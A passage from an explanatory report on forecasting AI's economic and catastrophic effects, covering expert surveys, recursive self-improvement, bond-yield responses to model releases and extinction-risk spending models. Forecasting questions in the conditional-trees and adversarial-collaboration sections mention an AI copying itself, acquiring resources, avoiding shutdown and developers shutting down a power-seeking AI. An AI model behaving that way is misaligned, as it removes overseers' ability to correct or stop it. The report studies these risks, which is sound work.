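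This is compatible with the failed tests, because AI can save researchers much time on code and experiments without inventing anything. It also doesn't show that λ + φ is above one. If AI gave researchers a single boost, progress would speed up at first whatever the returns were, and only later would the pace keep rising or fall back, depending on the returns. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding is a reason to take an explosion seriously, but outsiders cannot fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

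Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. This extrapolation assumes that the recent acceleration will continue. Whether it does depends on the returns to research.

### What would settle the question

These are the main unknowns and the best evidence on each:

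| Unknown | What depends on it | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that AI can do | Whether research input grows with A | Strong on engineering, weak on complete projects |
| λ + φ for AI software | Whether progress accelerates or fades | Estimates depend on how researchers measure input |
| Elasticity between researchers and computing power | Whether a shortage of chips stops the process | Historical data cannot easily separate the two |
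| Speed of automation elsewhere | How soon the wider economy grows faster | Historical estimates that rely on ChatGPT |
| Distance to the limits of efficiency | How large a burst can get | Almost none |

An AI company could run an experiment to narrow the uncertainty about two of these parameters. It could randomly assign similar research projects a small or large number of AI researchers and, separately, a small or large amount of computing power. If quadrupling both doubled the rate of progress, λ would be about 0.5. If adding researchers without adding computing power achieved almost nothing, the elasticity of substitution between them would be low and a software explosion much less likely.

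Measuring φ requires a comparison over time. The company could have the same AI system improve both an older and a newer training method, and record how much more work the newer one needs for the same percentage gain. The AI would have to not know what people had already discovered from the older method, and Epoch AI's test shows how easily that condition fails.

The experiment could help the foundation choose between Programmes A and B. Suppose its 30 percent probability of transformation combines a 50 percent chance that AI automates AI research with a 60 percent chance that this transforms the economy. The 60 percent is the average of two equally likely cases, 90 percent if λ + φ is above one and 30 percent if it is below. Learning that the sum is above one would raise the probability of transformation to 45 percent, and the foundation would switch to Programme A for a gain of 1.05 units.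 Since that result has an even chance, the expected gain from learning the answer is about 0.5 units.

Knowing for certain that AI will automate AI research would raise the probability to 60 percent and the gain to 2.4 units, so this knowledge is worth 1.2 units. Under these assumptions, better tests of whether AI can do research are more valuable than better estimates of the returns, although no test could give a certain answer.

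Funders cannot run most of this work themselves, because AI companies control the models, the computing power and the records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. Those figures are directly relevant to the table's first and third rows. Governments could require every leading developer to publish the same measurements in the same form, which would let outsiders see whether progress speeds up as AI's share of the research rises.

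## Surveys that separate capability from economic effect

When two experts disagree about growth in 2050, their forecasts alone do not show whether they disagree about how capable AI will become or about how such AI would affect the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, therefore asked about each separately.

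### The respondents and the scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and sampled 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.

The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it. Experts willing to spend that long on AI forecasts may see AI differently from the rest. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' responses by experience and region, which changed the results little, but this cannot correct for differences in opinion.

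Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030:

| Scenario | What AI can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write literature reviews like a capable PhD student; do half of one-day freelance software jobs; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | Do almost all five-day software jobs; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
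| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; finish years of research in months or days | 14.0% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

The AI experts gave moderate or rapid progress a 62 percent probability, and the economists gave it 61 percent. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, and an ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Because progress may be uneven, respondents forecast which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best overall match to actual progress.

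### Fast AI, ordinary growth

Respondents then forecast the US economy twice, once based on all their beliefs about AI and once assuming rapid AI progress. The table gives each group's median.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
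| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth in 2050, if progress is rapid | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in early 2025. Economists expect it to fall to 59.2 percent by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, mainly because the population is ageing. If progress is rapid, they expect it to fall to 55 percent, a further drop of roughly 10 million people. The richest tenth of households held 71 percent of wealth in 2023 and last held 80 percent in 1939, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

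These forecasts are far lower than the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, which implies average growth of nearly 8 percent a year over 2025–29 without any contribution from robots. Economists in the survey expect growth of 3.3 percent from AI that can also do most physical work.

Slow adoption explains part of the difference. Even if AI progresses rapidly, economists expect generative AI to assist with only 24 percent of working hours in 2030. In their written reasons, they pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and to shortages of power and chips.

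Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for the 2050 forecasts. By then the economists expect AI to assist with 62 percent of working hours under rapid progress, yet they raise their growth forecast only from 3.3 to 3.5 percent. They may expect severe bottlenecks, or they may have relied too much on past growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question. The economists are also very unsure. Under rapid progress, their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for growth in 2045–49 are 1 and 7 percent.

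### How the variance decomposition works

Suppose two economists both expect growth of 4 percent with rapid AI progress and 2 percent without it, but one puts the chance of rapid progress at 10 percent and the other at 30 percent. Their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 2.6 percent, and they disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Now suppose they both put the chance at 20 percent and still expect 2 percent growth without rapid progress, but one expects 3 percent with it and the other 5 percent. Their overall forecasts are again 2.2 and 2.6 percent, but now they disagree only about how much rapid progress would raise growth.

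To tell these cases apart across the whole sample, Karger and colleagues first fitted a probability curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts. They had all three forecasts only for the overall outlook and for rapid progress, so they combined slow and moderate progress into one case and worked out what each economist must believe about it. For the average, the calculation is:

growth without rapid progress = (overall growth − p × growth with rapid progress) ÷ (1 − p)

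Here p is the economist's probability of rapid progress. With an overall forecast of 2.5 percent, a rapid-progress forecast of 3.3 percent and p at 14 percent, the implied forecast without rapid progress is about 2.4 percent. The calculation excludes the 11 to 21 percent of economists, depending on the question, whose answers no coherent curve could fit.

The next step pools all the curves and measures their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Karger and colleagues then split the variance by scenario, and split each part again into economists' own uncertainty and the differences between them:

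| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will arrive | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will arrive | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

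In forecasts of growth to 2029, disagreement about AI's economic effects is about fifty times as large as disagreement about AI progress. Most of the variance, however, comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen in any given scenario.

The method somewhat understates disagreement about AI because it combines slow and moderate progress, so disagreement over which of the two is more likely counts as disagreement about economics. A quarter of economists gave slow progress a probability below 17 percent, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. The error is probably small for growth, though. If moderate progress is the only alternative, raising the probability of slow progress from 25 to 75 percent lowers an economist's expected growth by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points in economists' expectations for the same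 scenario.

A more serious limitation is that the result depends on the economists expecting rapid progress to have little effect on growth. If they all thought it would bring growth of 15 percent, raising the probability of rapid progress from 7 to 20 percent, roughly the middle half of their answers, would raise expected growth by about 1.7 percentage points, and disagreement about AI would matter a great deal.

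### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's explanation of why such forecasts differ: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

The published estimates make very different assumptions about AI. Korinek and Suh's 2024 model produces growth of about 18 percent a year because it assumes machines can do all work within 20 years. Economists at the International Monetary Fund, who apply Acemoglu's formula to Europe, get 0.2 percentage points a year because they assume AI affects few tasks. Modellers also do not always believe their models' outputs. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said he does not personally predict 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

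Both conclusions can therefore be right about the forecasts they cover. Modellers choose how capable to make their AI, so capability explains much of the spread between models. The survey described the same AI to every economist, and few expected anything like explosive growth. Some may still have pictured different AI when they read the same description. Karger and colleagues report that respondents who departed from the description of the rapid scenario mostly assumed better software and worse robots, but they think such differences had a limited effect. A more direct test would ask the people who produced the fourteen estimates to forecast growth for an identical scenario.

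The survey's result gives a finance ministry a reason to fund research on adoption and bottlenecks before more tests of AI's abilities. But better forecasts may not settle the ministry's choice of policy. The public's growth forecasts are close to the economists', yet 57 percent of the public support a federal job guarantee, compared with 14 percent of economists.

### What AI had already done by late 2026

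By December 2026, AI could do much of the cognitive work described in the slow scenario. AI agents often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they could do the online grocery shopping that the scenario also mentions. In mathematics, AI had reached part of the rapid scenario. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

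Forecasters had not expected this so soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, the institute's repeated survey of leading AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy experts. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the panel's median expert gave AI only a 20 percent chance of substantially helping to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. The result is evidence that progress in mathematics was faster than most of the panel expected, though one surprise does not prove that the panel is badly calibrated.

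Other parts of the moderate and rapid scenarios were still missing. AI did poorly at original AI research in Epoch AI's test, and no robo-taxi could drive everywhere a person can. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's view that AI is increasingly able to run laboratory equipment remotely, a step towards the moderate scenario's autonomous laboratories.

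Slow progress now looks much less likely than the 39 percent that economists gave it, since AI would have to improve very little between 2026 and 2030. Lowering that probability raises their growth forecast only slightly. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–29 are 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 with moderate and 3.3 with rapid. These average 2.5 percent when weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. Ruling out slow progress, and raising the other probabilities in proportion, lifts the average to 2.8 percent. Even certainty about rapid progress would lift it only to 3.3 percent.

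Clark gives a figure of $44 trillion for 2030, which he calls outlandish and ties to "singularity-like conditions". The economists' overall forecast has real US GDP reaching almost exactly that level in 2050. News about AI's abilities cannot close this twenty-year gap unless economists also change their view of how those abilities affect growth.

### Newer forecasts of growth and catastrophe

LEAP's February 2026 survey offers some evidence that economic forecasts depend little on beliefs about AI. Its respondents thought rapid AI progress was more likely than respondents to the main survey did, but Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts.

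Experts in an earlier LEAP forecast predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. This figure is often misreported as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress by 2030. The institute has since corrected its wording.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on the tenth LEAP survey, from June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5 percent a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent. The foundation from the earlier example could adopt that view and count 10 percent growth as transformative. Even if it knew that rapid progress was coming, it would then put the probability of transformation far below one third.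 It would still choose Programme B, so a perfect forecast of AI capability would have no value for this decision.

The same forecast could be very useful to a funder concerned with human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance that by 2100 an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts that chance at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. A funder who would back a large safety programme only if the chance were above 5 percent should therefore care a great deal which scenario occurs. Rapid progress may also affect who holds power. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly one-in-four chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

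These risk forecasts deserve less confidence than the growth forecasts, because nobody has a record of predicting such catastrophes. The difference between 2 and 10 percent also can't be attributed entirely to faster AI, since a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways.

### Measuring which questions would change minds

A funder who cares about extinction must make decisions before 2100, but some earlier events may indicate which long-run forecasts are right. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) measured how much the answers to questions that resolve earlier would change forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the human population below 5,000.

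Their measure is the expected size of the change in belief. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 2 percent and sees a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a major disaster by 2030. The forecaster would raise the extinction forecast to 11 percent if the disaster happened and lower it to 1 percent if it did not. The average change is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 percentage points. An event that would raise the forecast to 50 percent but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening is less informative by this measure, because the average change is about 0.1 points.

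McCaslin and colleagues also express the result as a share of what a perfect answer would provide. One of several ways to calculate this share is to measure uncertainty by variance. The forecaster then starts with a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The answer to the disaster question is expected to remove 0.1 × 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0009 of this, or about 4.6 percent.

To find good questions, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each for reasonably likely events that would shift their estimate of extinction, then turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters rated a selection of these against the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. The highest scores were:

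| Question from the interviews | Share of uncertainty resolved | Question from the platforms | Share of uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success at aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or assets | 3.55% | A long-running bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
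| Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. A question about deep learning revenue scored six times as high as the best platform question, so an ordinary economic statistic can be relevant to extinction risk.

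With only eight raters, one or two unusual people could change the averages considerably. The raters were also relatively sceptical about AI risk, whereas the interviewed experts were mostly worried about it. The superforecasters found questions about concrete harms most informative, while the experts also valued questions about whether developers had aligned AI with human intentions. The comparison with the platforms is also somewhat unfair, because people there pick questions for many reasons besides their bearing on extinction.

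A question can score highly without being worth answering, because the measure counts any change in belief, even one that changes no decision. Suppose a safety programme is worth funding at any extinction risk above 0.5 percent. A forecaster who puts the risk at 2 percent would fund it, and would still fund it after moving to 11 percent or 1 percent.

### When worried and unworried forecasters work together

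The institute also brought the two camps together in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents jointly look for evidence that would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports that, among the 22 participants, the worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent and the sceptical group's was 0.12 percent.

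The two groups worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would move their forecasts most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between their forecasts by only about 1 percentage point. Weeks of discussion had not moved either group much towards the other.

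The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, including harm short of extinction, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Much of their dispute may therefore be about how soon the harm would come and whether it would extend to extinction, which an evaluation before 2030 can do little to resolve. A funder who has to act this decade will probably have to choose while they still disagree, and could look for programmes that both groups consider worth the cost.

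## Bond yields as a measure of what investors expect

Some economists have compared survey forecasts about AI with the bond market, because investors lose money if they misjudge the next thirty years, while survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until the borrower repays, and it falls when the bond's price rises. The argument about AI concerns real yields, which are yields after inflation. The US government sells some bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, and their yields measure long-term real interest rates fairly directly.

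### Why growth and extinction should both raise rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they think it will go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save for that time, and some would like to borrow against their future wealth. People who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save for it either. In both cases people lend less, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

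In the simplest version of the theory, the rate is the sum of three terms:

real interest rate = impatience + risk aversion × expected growth + annual extinction hazard

Impatience is how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait. Risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. The hazard is the probability per year that humanity dies out. With impatience of 1 percent, risk aversion of 2 and a hazard of zero, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 5 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 21 percent. Chow and colleagues define the good outcome as growth above 30 percent a year, which implies a rate above 31 percent even if risk aversion is only 1.

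Opposite beliefs about the future can raise the real interest rate by the same amount. If it rises by 1 percentage point, investors may expect growth to be half a point faster, or they may expect an extra 1 percent chance of extinction every year, which compounds to 26 percent over thirty years.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. Extinction would make all shares worthless, and the company that builds transformative AI may not be listed on a stock exchange.

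The formula treats growth as certain, but investors are unsure about it, which makes bond yields a considerably weaker signal of what they expect. Suppose growth stays at 2 percent for twenty years and may then jump to 10 percent. A bond that pays one dollar in thirty years is worth about 22 cents today if the jump will not come, but only 4.5 cents if it will, because an extra dollar matters little to people that rich. Investors who think both futures are possible will pay the probability-weighted average of the two prices, and most of that average comes from the higher price, in the future without the jump.

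| Chance that growth jumps in year 20 | 30-year real yield | Rate implied for years 20 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 10.3% | 21.0% |

Even a 30 percent chance of transformation raises the 30-year yield by less than one percentage point. The last column shows a forward rate, which is the rate that today's bond prices imply for lending between two future dates. It rises more because it excludes the twenty years before any transformation.

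### Growth and interest rates in past data

Chow and colleagues tested whether real interest rates rise with expected growth. They used yields on inflation-linked bonds where they could. For a larger sample, they took ordinary bond yields and subtracted professional forecasters' ten-year inflation forecasts, using surveys from 89 countries. In every comparison, real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth. A June 2026 version of the paper finds the same link between real rates and the growth that countries later achieved, as Andrews and Farboodi report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025).

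Real rates respond less to expected growth than the worked example assumes. When expected growth rises by 1 point, real rates rise by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of about half a point, rather than the example's 2 points. At the average response, growth of 10 percent would lift the rate by 4 points rather than 16, and a 30 percent chance of the jump in year 20 would lift the 30-year yield by only about a third of a point. Changes in expected growth also explain at most 10 percent of the variation in rate changes. The sample excludes changes in growth forecasts of more than half a point between surveys, so it contains no change as large as transformative AI might cause.

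Evidence on how people would respond to the prospect of extinction is only indirect, and comes from individuals whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The prospect of extinction might reduce saving even more than the prospect of an early death, because someone who expects to die young can still save for their children.

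At the end of 2022, the ten-year US real rate was 1.6 percent. Based on a simple fit to past data, that rate implies growth of 2.6 percent a year over the following decade, though Chow and colleagues warn against taking the number seriously. In the forum post that first set out the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish inferred from low 30- to 50-year real rates that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating it. The table above suggests a third possibility, that investors see a moderate chance of transformation but yields barely reflect it.

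The level of rates is also a poor guide because the formula can overstate it. With a risk aversion of 2 and economic growth of 2 percent a year, the formula gives an interest rate of 5 percent, about three times the actual rate in 2022. Changes in rates are more informative because the formula's error in ordinary times may stay roughly constant.

Expecting transformative AI does not always raise interest rates. If AI makes the future much harder to predict, people save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. With a risk aversion of 2, uncertainty about growth with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points lowers the rate by 2 points. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". If it comes as new products that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich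 they get, and they would have no reason to save less. The same is true if people care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. In these last two cases, fear of extinction would still raise rates but expected growth would not, so a rise would reflect only that fear.

### Yields around AI releases

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi study how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term US yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. Yields typically began falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers often had early access.

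Yields move for many reasons, so the falls could be a coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi checked this with a permutation test. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year as the real releases, and measured how yields moved around each set. When they measured from 15 trading days before each date to 15 days after, changes as extreme as the real ones appeared in about 1 percent of the random sets or fewer for bonds of five years or more.

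Testing many maturities makes a chance result more likely, and adjusting for this raises the figure to about 4 percent. For a window of 30 trading days on each side of a release, it is 13 percent. A second test, which keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the yields in time, gives 8 and 15 percent respectively. The evidence that yields fell around releases is therefore moderately good, but the evidence that they stayed lower for weeks is weaker.

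Andrews and Farboodi separated releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them using forecasts from Metaculus, a public website where users predict when the first general AI system will appear. The median predicted date moved earlier around 17 releases, which Andrews and Farboodi count as good news about AI progress, and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17. After the adjustment for many maturities, such a result would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time in the shorter window and 4 percent of the time in the longer one. Yields did not change detectably around the other 13. The falls around good news remain when any three of the dates are removed, and also after adjusting for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

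If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but the 13 releases classed as bad news did not. They may not really have been bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good releases and by 0.5 points around these 13.

Andrews and Farboodi calculated how much investors' beliefs would have to change to explain these falls. If the falls came entirely from changes in expected consumption growth, and risk aversion is 2, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or 1.47 points across all 30 releases. If they came instead from the perceived chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, the average release lowered that chance by 0.098 percentage points a year, or 2.93 points in total.

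Both totals are hard to believe. Investors who expected 2 percent growth before ChatGPT would now expect about 0.5 percent. The annual chance of an extreme outcome must have been at least 2.93 percent to fall by 2.93 points, which implies at least a 59 percent chance within thirty years. Other news may have pushed beliefs back up between releases, but in that case the releases are a poor guide to what investors believe overall.

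### Rival explanations

Taken literally, the formula implies that investors expect less growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes after good news about AI. Expecting less growth would make sense if they think AI will do the economy more harm than good. The other explanation requires them to think that better AI makes extinction or abundance less likely. If either outcome made money worthless, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both become worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices in the same proportion. But at long maturities, the prices of ordinary bonds rose more, so a lower chance of these outcomes cannot be the whole explanation.

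Yields could also fall because AI makes some people richer and others poorer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca. In Maresca's model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may depend on wages that AI threatens, as office workers do in the extreme scenario for 2030. They save more because they expect to be poorer, even though the economy as a whole booms.

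The economist Ricardo Caballero gives a related explanation, in which the gains go to wealthy households, who save a larger share of what they have. The extra saving pushes rates down, even though everyone may be getting richer. A difficulty for both explanations is that share prices should have risen if AI news made shareholders richer, but neither the US stock market as a whole nor the chipmaker Nvidia's shares moved unusually around the releases.

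*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests that AI makes US government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy but much of federal spending does not. The CBO estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending, such as Social Security, by only $43 billion. Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully took it into account. Elsewhere in the article they put the fall in yields at 1.01 points, so the estimate is rough.

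This explanation requires investors to change their beliefs only slightly. The ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over the fifteen days around 17 releases. On their first figure, that corresponds to only about 0.01 points of extra growth a year. But investors would also have to trust Congress not to give the extra revenue away, as it did with tax cuts in 2001 and 2003. Andrews and Farboodi also report that the price of insurance against a US government default did not clearly move around releases. That is only weak evidence against the explanation, because Kung and colleagues expect most of the fall in yields to come from lower expected inflation and a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds.

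### Open-weight models

Almost all of these releases were of closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and covers 24 closed and 23 open releases. Thirty-year yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

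Open models tend to be less capable, and many are Chinese, but Björkegren finds that neither fact explains the difference. The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, because in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models are open-weight, yields still fell around good news, though less clearly.

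Björkegren's result makes it much harder to infer beliefs about transformative AI from yields. Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is not obvious why one kind should make growth or extinction more likely and the other less. Yields may have responded differently because more firms borrow to invest when they can run a model themselves. That difference would reflect who pays for computers over the next few years rather than expectations about the long-run future. Releases of one kind may also have coincided by chance with other news that affected yields.

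### Real rates in 2026 and what would be informative

Long-term real rates looked fairly ordinary in 2026. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", estimate the natural rate, which is the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks have passed. Their median estimate fell by more than 1 percentage point between 2007 and 2021, then rose by slightly more than a point by the end of 2025, returning to about its 2007 level. Matthew Klein, who writes the economics newsletter *The Overshoot*, pointed out in 2026 that real yields were still well below their level at the start of the 1990s productivity boom. Real yields rose during that boom.

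The recent rise in real rates does not appear to reflect growing confidence in AI. Christensen and Rudebusch find that their estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day windows around 26 AI releases. News about government deficits explains about a fifth of the rise, and news from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, explains none. Real rates can therefore rise by most of a percentage point for reasons that economists cannot identify, so any smaller movement is nearly useless as evidence about AI.

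Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the natural rate of interest. Michael Barr, a governor, has raised his estimate of the rate because of higher productivity, and expects AI to push it up by increasing investment. Kevin Warsh, the chair, expects AI to hold down inflation, which Christensen and Rudebusch take to imply a lower natural rate. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, the bond manager PIMCO also interprets the falls in yields around AI model releases as a sign that investors expect lower rates in the long run.

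Investors may also be wrong about AI. Mistakes about transformative AI are harder for markets to correct than most, because traders who know better may be unable to profit from them. A trader who expects extinction gains from betting on higher rates only if other investors come to agree early enough for the trader to spend the winnings. Technology companies, whose managers have studied AI more closely than most bond traders, seem to expect larger effects than bond investors do. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 study by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, who infer high but very uncertain growth expectations from these companies' investment. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's expectations had yet to show up in interest rates.

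Real interest rates matter to a finance ministry regardless of why they change. With US federal debt at about 101 percent of GDP, a lasting rise of 1 percentage point would eventually add about 1 percent of GDP a year to the government's interest costs.

The foundation choosing between Programmes A and B can learn much less from bond yields. In the example with a risk aversion of 2, raising the chance of transformation from 30 percent to one third, the point at which the foundation would switch to Programme A, raises the 30-year yield by only 0.12 percentage points. A funder concerned with survival has the same problem, because the yield would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points if the chance of extinction within thirty years went from 2 to 10 percent. Neither change would stand out from ordinary bond market movements.

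A fall in yields is also uninformative because it has too many explanations, but a large rise would be informative, especially in the forward rate for years 20 to 30. If that rate rose by slightly more than 3 percentage points, the implied chance of the jump to 10 percent growth would be about one third with a risk aversion of 2, and about 80 percent with the weaker link that Chow and colleagues found in past data. The foundation would have reason to switch in either case. The rise would be more convincing if it appeared in inflation-linked bonds in several countries at once, without a matching change in forecasts of government debt.

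Even then, the foundation would need other evidence before it moved its money, because a forward rate 3 percentage points higher could equally mean that investors saw a roughly one-in-four chance of human extinction during that decade.

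## Jones's estimate of how much to spend on extinction risk

Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing human extinction, even though they cannot infer its probability from bond prices. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, calculates what chance of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), calculates how much to spend on lowering that chance.

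### The risk worth taking for faster growth

The acceptable risk depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives the benefit of each level of consumption. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the total benefit stays below a fixed limit.

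Jones sets the scale for utility using estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. A year of life today therefore has a utility of 6. If risk aversion is 2, utility cannot exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth better.

AI is worth adopting if

(1 − δ) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

where δ is a one-time chance that AI kills everyone. With a risk aversion of 2, welfare per person alive today is

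7 ÷ (0.01 + m) − 1 ÷ (0.01 + m + g)

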